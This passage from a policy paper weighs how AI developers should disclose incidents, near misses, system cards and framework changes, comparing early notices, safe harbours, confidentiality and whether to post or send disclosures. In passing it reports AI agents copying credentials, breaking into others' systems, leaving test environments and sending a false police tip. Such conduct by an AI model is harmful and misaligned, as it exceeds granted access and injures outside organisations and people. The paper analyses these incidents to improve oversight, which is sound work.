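Posting the news instead would probably reach fewer people. In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2021) studied people's web browsing and found that only 16 percent visited a page about any of six widely publicised security incidents. It would be better to send individuals fewer notices, and only when there is something for them to do. Companies can also do some of the work for them. Some already reset customers' passwords automatically after a leak, and an AI developer whose agent had copied credentials could ask the issuing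 service to cancel them.

### Early mistakes and dangerous details

An early notice can be wrong and may harm the person it concerns. Takáts mentions a false money-laundering report about Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. A mistaken notice about AI agents could lead a hospital to shut down a system that no agent had touched.

Waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. OpenAI's Medicare email was late and still left out the stolen credentials. A first notice should separate confirmed facts from guesses, and any correction should go to everyone who received the notice. Correcting a notice is easier than correcting a web page, because the sender knows who has the earlier version.

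Even accurate details can be dangerous. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept reports or that recipients could misuse them, and propose giving recipients different versions. An incident report to other developers would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data. Only some government agencies would learn about certain dangerous capabilities. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise proposes sending information about insider threats mainly to regulators in confidence.

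Confidentiality creates its own risk, because an office that collects such reports becomes a target for hackers. Confidentiality also can't justify withholding the details victims need to make repairs.

### Will companies look less hard for trouble?

A company that must hand over bad test results may run fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues list this among the risks of mandatory disclosure, along with lawsuits and reputational damage, but don't measure how often it happens. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas make the legal worry reasonable.

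They suggest safe harbours modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. These resemble the fine-free period that Takáts proposed for banks, although Takáts wanted to discourage needless reports and AI regulators would want to encourage candid ones. The protection should be narrow, because full immunity would let companies excuse almost anything by reporting it. A law could stop regulators from using a prompt and honest report as evidence against a company but still let them use the company's logs. A developer that ran a reckless test could still face a penalty, and one that hid what it knew would lose the protection.

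Kolt and colleagues also propose removing the developer's name from reports that go to competitors and outside experts, but keeping it in those that go to government offices. They admit that readers may be able to guess the name from the tests described. That would happen often, because there are only a few frontier developers.

### Who hears first, and who never hears?

Private notices can favour insiders. In 2025 a group of developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that details of how they used it were unclear. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute information should receive it. This gives companies a reason to join, but a small developer or a university outside the group could go unwarned about a flaw in its own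 systems. The rule makes sense for research on safeguards, but an urgent warning should go to everyone known to be exposed.

Private notices could also replace public ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reporting from voluntary sharing, which may include informal briefings to a regulator. Briefings can inform officials early, but a company could later cite them as proof of openness even though nobody outside the briefing knew what it had said. There seems to be no research on whether this happens.

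Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Some uses of incident data depend on such a record, such as insurers' estimates of risk from past incidents, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions. That is another reason to keep a public log of confidential reports and to add a fuller account once the danger has passed.

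### What reformers propose

GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which developer's agent was responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports.
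7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would cover most of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during tests or training. Identifying agents would help people who receive messages like Claude's false police tip. Preserved data would let an investigator check when a company first had evidence of an incident, and so whether it reported on time. The list has no separate recommendation on telling the victims, although telling them would have helped most in the Medicare case.

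Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of how developers build and deploy their models, including current and planned training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms, near misses and safeguards. Within government, reports could go to the agency that knows the subject, such as a cybersecurity agency for reports about hacking.

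The paper, some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that these categories overlap, since a training method that makes a model safer may also be a trade secret. A larger gap is that the scheme does not include affected organisations or the public. It dates from 2024, before developers' agents began breaking into other people's computers.

### Should disclosure wait for a model's release?

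Release is a convenient time to disclose, because companies already write a system card then. But they are also in the greatest hurry then, so they are likely to rush anything that holds up the release and do it badly. A model can also do harm without being released, as in the Hugging Face breach.

Suppose a developer starts using a model internally on 5 January 2027 and releases it on 20 June. A report tied to the release would come 166 days after internal use began. A quarterly report on 31 March would come after 85 days, and the launch would not depend on staff finishing it.

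Quarterly reports can still miss the first weeks of a new model's use. That is tolerable if tests of the previous model are a fair guide to the next one and the safeguards have some margin for error. If progress speeds up, reports would have to be more frequent. IAPS would instead require a report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That report would arrive sooner, but the requirement could recreate the rush at an earlier date, and companies will resist publishing details of models they have not announced.

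Customers still need a system card on the day they can buy the model. It is probably best to keep that deadline and add a regular report on internal models. Regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter version. California already receives confidential summaries, so it would mainly need to add the public version.

### Four choices for lawmakers

For incidents, a short early notice followed by a full report is better than a single complete account. Recipients have more to read and some of the early facts will be wrong, but they can start repairs sooner. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach for software. A system card is better published once, when it is complete, because readers gain little from a half-finished one.

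Choosing what should trigger a report is harder. A narrow trigger keeps the number of reports down and is easier to enforce, but it misses warnings. Fischer and Presta wrote in late November 2026 that no AI breakout had clearly met the definition in the state laws. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already used the Hugging Face breach to argue for better information-sharing rules. A broad trigger makes sense for frontier developers if it names specific events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or using credentials without permission. A duty to report anything "concerning" would encourage the defensive filing seen in banking.

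A notification deadline that runs from discovery limits delay but produces more false alarms, while one that runs from determination gives officials better information but lets the company delay. New York's use of a reasonable belief as the starting point is a good compromise, though it works only if investigators can later find out what the company knew and when.

Telling only the regulator keeps sensitive facts among fewer people and may protect an investigation. But the regulator usually can't repair the victim's system, and the firewall experiment suggests that messages passed through intermediaries lead to fewer repairs. Developers should tell the victim and the regulator at the same time, giving the victim technical details and the regulator a wider account of the failure.

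### What to send and what to post

The matrix rates the evidence for each choice. "Moderate" means good studies in a similar field or several well-documented AI cases. "Weak" means a few cases or a looser comparison, and "very weak" means mostly reasoning. No cell has strong evidence because no known test has compared posting AI disclosures with sending them. For system cards and frameworks, the last column refers to customers.

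| Disclosure | Regulators | Researchers | General public | Affected organisations and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Both (weak): an email costs little and saves officials from checking websites | Post (moderate): outside experts already find cards and catch problems | Post (weak): few will read it, but reporters and rankings pass on the main points | Both (weak): drug warnings suggest sending a short notice if customers must do something |
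| Framework change | Both (weak): readers miss unmarked edits, but alerts are untested | Both (weak): a marked-up copy shows what changed | Post (very weak): most people have nothing to do | Post, and send if it affects how they use the model (very weak) |
| Incident with a known victim | Both (moderate): official reports did not inform the public in 2026 | Both (weak): post the lessons and warn developers who may share the flaw | Post (weak): few people look, but notices to everyone would teach them to ignore notices | Send (moderate): in randomised software trials, direct notices led to more repairs |
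| Near miss | Send (weak): OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face breach | Both (very weak): share the lessons, without names if necessary | Post (very weak): totals and short summaries are enough | Send if there is something to check or fix (weak) |
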